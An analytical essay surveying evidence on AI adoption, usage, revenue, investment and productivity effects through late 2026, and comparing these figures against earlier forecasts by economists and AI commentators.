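Under the new wording, 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 percent. The two differ because most firms are tiny. If nine firms have five workers each, one has 55, and only that one uses AI, the adoption rate is 10 percent by number of firms and 55 percent by employment.

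The share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 25 percent in about eleven months. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve and eventually reaches every firm, that pace implies it would take a little under ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent. The estimate could be anywhere from eight to fourteen years, because the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17 to 20 percent for the starting figure, covering December to May. Most earlier innovations took 15 to 30 years, so AI is spreading faster than usual, though hybrid corn took only 4 to 12 years. But a firm counts as a user if one person in accounts asks a chatbot for help, which is a much smaller change than planting a field with new seed.

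Firms used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than 25 percent within six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. By the end of 2025, their forecasts were about right. The latest share is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

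Other sources give much higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several, including a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and an index based on payments through the finance company Ramp. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) adds a survey of individuals. The figures differ mostly because the sources cover different people and measure different things.

| Whom the figure covers | What counts as using AI | Share |
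|---|---|---|
| US businesses of every size, late 2026 | Use in any business function | 25% |
| People in the US, November 2025 | Using generative AI for work | 41% |
| US businesses in Ramp's payment data, September 2026 | Paying for an AI product that month | 56% |
| 1,719 McKinsey respondents in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Their organisation's regular use in at least one function | nearly 90% |

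More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, so the survey is a poor guide to small businesses. The Census figure is the best guide for the typical business, but it is too low for the typical worker.

### How much people use it

The polling company Gallup surveys more than 20,000 randomly recruited American employees each quarter. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the latest figures, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* give the earlier ones.

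| | Use AI at work daily | A few times a week or more | A few times a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 8% | 19% | 40% |
| August 2025 | 10% | 23% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 13% | 28% | 50% |
| August 2026 | 16% | 32% | 53% |

In the year to August 2026, the share of employees who use AI at all grew by 18 percent, and the share who use it daily grew by 60 percent. The first figure alone would make it look as if AI is levelling off. Daily use varies widely by industry, from 44 percent in technology and 29 percent in finance to between 8 and 17 percent in most others.

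In the CESifo working paper *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) followed more than 30,000 members of Gallup's panel from 2023 to early 2026. After 2024, most of the growth in frequent AI use came from occasional users becoming frequent ones.

Makridis, who focused on what managers do, found that employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after adjusting for demographics. This was the strongest link Makridis found. These employees also tended to report good feedback from their managers and trust in their leaders, which suggests that people infer a strategy more from their boss's behaviour than from an official document.

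The direction of cause is doubtful, since people who use AI all day are more likely to notice that a strategy exists. Makridis's results on morale show how much such comparisons can shrink. In a simple comparison between people, having a clear strategy improved the relationship between frequent AI use and engagement at work by 0.21 standard deviations. When Makridis compared the same people at different times, this fell to 0.06. (Makridis works at Gallup, which sells advice to managers.)

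Better management would have a limited effect even if strategy explained the whole 27-point difference in frequent use. About 26 percent of employees say their organisation has communicated a clear plan. Giving one to the other 74 percent would then raise frequent use by 20 points, from 32 to 52 percent. If the effect shrank as much as the effect on engagement did, the gain would be about 6 points.

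How often people use AI doesn't measure how much work it does. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. Among those with jobs, 55 percent don't use AI regularly. A third use it at least monthly and say it saves them an hour a week or more. That third includes the 9 percent of workers who say they save at least eight hours a week. These 9 percent account for more than half of all the time saved.

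These figures imply a minimum average time saving for the whole workforce. If 9 percent of workers save exactly eight hours a week and another 24 percent save exactly one, the average across all workers, including non-users, is just under an hour, or about 2.5 percent of a 38-hour week. The true average would be higher if workers' estimates were accurate, but people are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them.

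### What customers and investors spend

Spending has grown much faster than use. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is their recent revenue scaled to a full year.

| | Combined annualised revenue | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
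| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 3.5-fold in under eight months |

Large companies rarely grow this fast. The surge in 2026 may have come from coding agents, which crossed a threshold of usefulness late in 2025 (You and Bye). The total slightly overstates the industry's revenue, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own share.

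Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. It later rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), a pace that would increase revenue about 2.4-fold in a year. The company also returned to an operating loss in the third quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue is $20 billion below its earlier projections, according to a news report cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

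You and Bye estimate the whole market for generative AI at close to $200 billion a year, and the revenue of the two leading companies at about a thousandth of the world economy. If that revenue kept tripling every year, which they do not forecast, it would equal today's world economy in roughly six years. They argue that within that time either the growth must slow sharply or AI must have transformed the economy, so each further year of tripling is evidence about which will happen.

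Goldman puts worldwide capital spending on AI at more than $1 trillion for 2026, about five times what customers pay for generative AI, according to Lichtenberg. In the United States, investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP. AI's clearest effect on jobs so far has come from this spending. Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the industry's normal trend would imply. These workers are producing AI's inputs, so their employment does not show whether the finished data centres will raise output elsewhere.

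### What it adds to output

In 2026, 37 percent of respondents to McKinsey's survey of companies credited AI with at least some effect on their company's operating profit, about the same as in 2025 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). About 6 percent called the effect significant and put it at 5 percent of profits or more, a share that also stayed flat. Yet 80 percent of the same respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive.

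Gallup finds a similar gap in organisations that have introduced AI, where 65 percent of employees say it has helped their productivity but only 14 percent strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) finds that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how they collaborate. A study summarised by AI Forecast Ledger found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished programs, because people still had to review it all. Human review is a weak link inside a single department, but it may not remain one, since AI can also learn to review code.

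Records of what firms produced and what workers earned are better evidence than surveys of opinion. Two studies use such records, though both describe older technology. In one, Kristina McElheran and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to compare American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Those that adopted AI in production became less productive in the short run. A simple comparison put the loss at 1.33 percentage points, but it rose to as much as 60 points after the researchers corrected for firms with the most to gain adopting first. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size because the estimates are so far apart. The losses fell mostly on older firms. Manufacturers that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, as the productivity J-curve predicts, although this finding excludes adopters that went out of business.

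In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in eleven occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including software development, teaching and journalism. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their working time. The researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. This is strong evidence about the first two years but limited evidence about 2026, because the workers had chatbots, not agents that finish a day's programming on their own. American users in Lazer and colleagues' survey report saving at least 5 percent of their time on average, which suggests that the gains have grown, if the two surveys are comparable.

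Employers have begun to blame AI for some job cuts. Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The number hasn't risen steadily. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 such cuts announced in May and only 1,265 in October. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman still expects a wave of layoffs, but later.

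Layoff counts leave out people whom firms never hired. A Stanford study from August found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). If that holds up, it is the largest effect on workers measured so far, but it covers a small part of the workforce. Goldman's economists described the effects in August as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

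National productivity statistics are too imprecise to show whether AI has raised output per hour. If American workers save 2.5 percent of their hours and firms turn all of that time into extra output, the gain, spread over the four years since ChatGPT, would add a little over 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. Official figures regularly move by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons. Weak hiring makes them harder still to interpret. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. If output holds up while firms stop hiring, output per worker will rise, and the statistics alone won't show whether AI was the cause.

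### How the forecasts have done

In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had scored 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October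 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

"Almost everyone" may slightly overstate how many forecasters underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. Respondents missed badly on only one test, which measures hacking skill, and there they also underestimated progress. The most aggressive forecasts have overestimated it. Progress has been slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, first estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was moving at 65 percent of the speed they had described, and later raised this to about 75 percent. Revenue, however, has grown faster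 than in the scenario, which gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd's scoring also shows that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd had written that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while." People underestimated what AI would be able to do and what customers would pay for it, but not how much it would change the economy as a whole. If the economy had responded to AI's abilities as many of these forecasters assumed, their low forecasts for AI should have made their economic forecasts too low as well.

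### What each position predicted for these years

A technology that has had a small effect on output so far may have a large one later. If its total contribution starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every year, it will eventually overtake that of a technology that adds a steady 0.4 percent each year.

| Years since the start | Steady technology | Doubling technology |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
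| 6 | 2.4% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 102% |

After four years, nobody could tell them apart by their total effect, only by how fast that effect was growing. For AI, that growth rate varies enormously depending on the measure.

| Measure | About a year ago | Latest | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion | $17 billion | 12-fold |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $13 billion | over $40 billion | 3-fold |
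| Employees who use AI daily | 10% | 16% | 60% |
| Businesses that use AI | 18% | 25% | about 40% |
| Companies reporting any effect on profit | 37% | 37% | none |
| Companies reporting a large effect on profit | 6% | 6% | none |

The figure for Anthropic's revenue a year ago comes from The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Growth is slower in the measures closer to output. The bottom two rows deserve some caution because the share of companies reporting an effect can stay the same while the effect grows at each company.

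These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's position best. Before most of the figures existed, they predicted that products would spread sooner than the reorganisation that makes them valuable. Tinkoff and colleagues find that the companies reporting large profits from AI are also the ones that redesigned their work around it, although well-run companies may be better at both. The revenue is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because customers who gain almost nothing don't usually triple their spending every year. Either customers are gaining more than their accounts show, or they are paying in advance for gains they expect.

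Aschenbrenner also expected a slow start, followed by a jump once drop-in AI workers arrived, so today's low figures are consistent with his forecast. The surge in revenue from coding agents could be an early example of such a jump in a single occupation. His investment forecasts have held up well too. He projected $520 billion for 2026. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, put the likely total at $650 to $700 billion, and Goldman's latest figure is higher still.

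In Jones and Tonetti's model, the important years are still to come. If past trends continue, the model predicts that growth will rise too slowly for four years of data to confirm or refute it. Acemoglu's forecast of a productivity gain of at most 0.66 percent over ten years is easier to test. Workers report saving 2.5 percent of their hours, and because labour accounts for about two thirds of costs, this could raise productivity by about 1.7 percent. If firms turned just two fifths of the reported savings into output, the gain would already exceed his ten-year limit. His forecast now depends on workers overstating their savings by enough to keep the gain below that limit, which they may be doing.

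Hanson's view that no firm can leave its trading partners behind has also held up. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it in the next twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $70 billion is close to its entire annual revenue, and nearly all of it goes to other companies. McKinsey's survey provides limited evidence against Hanson's view, since 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. Hanson thought that specialised suppliers would nearly always beat in-house production. This may be changing in software, though nobody has yet reported a similar trend in steel or gearboxes.

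These figures show that investors will put more than a trillion dollars a year into AI well before most companies can see an effect on their profits. They provide little evidence about whether automated industry could supply itself, although the 319,000 extra construction workers show that people still build the data centres.
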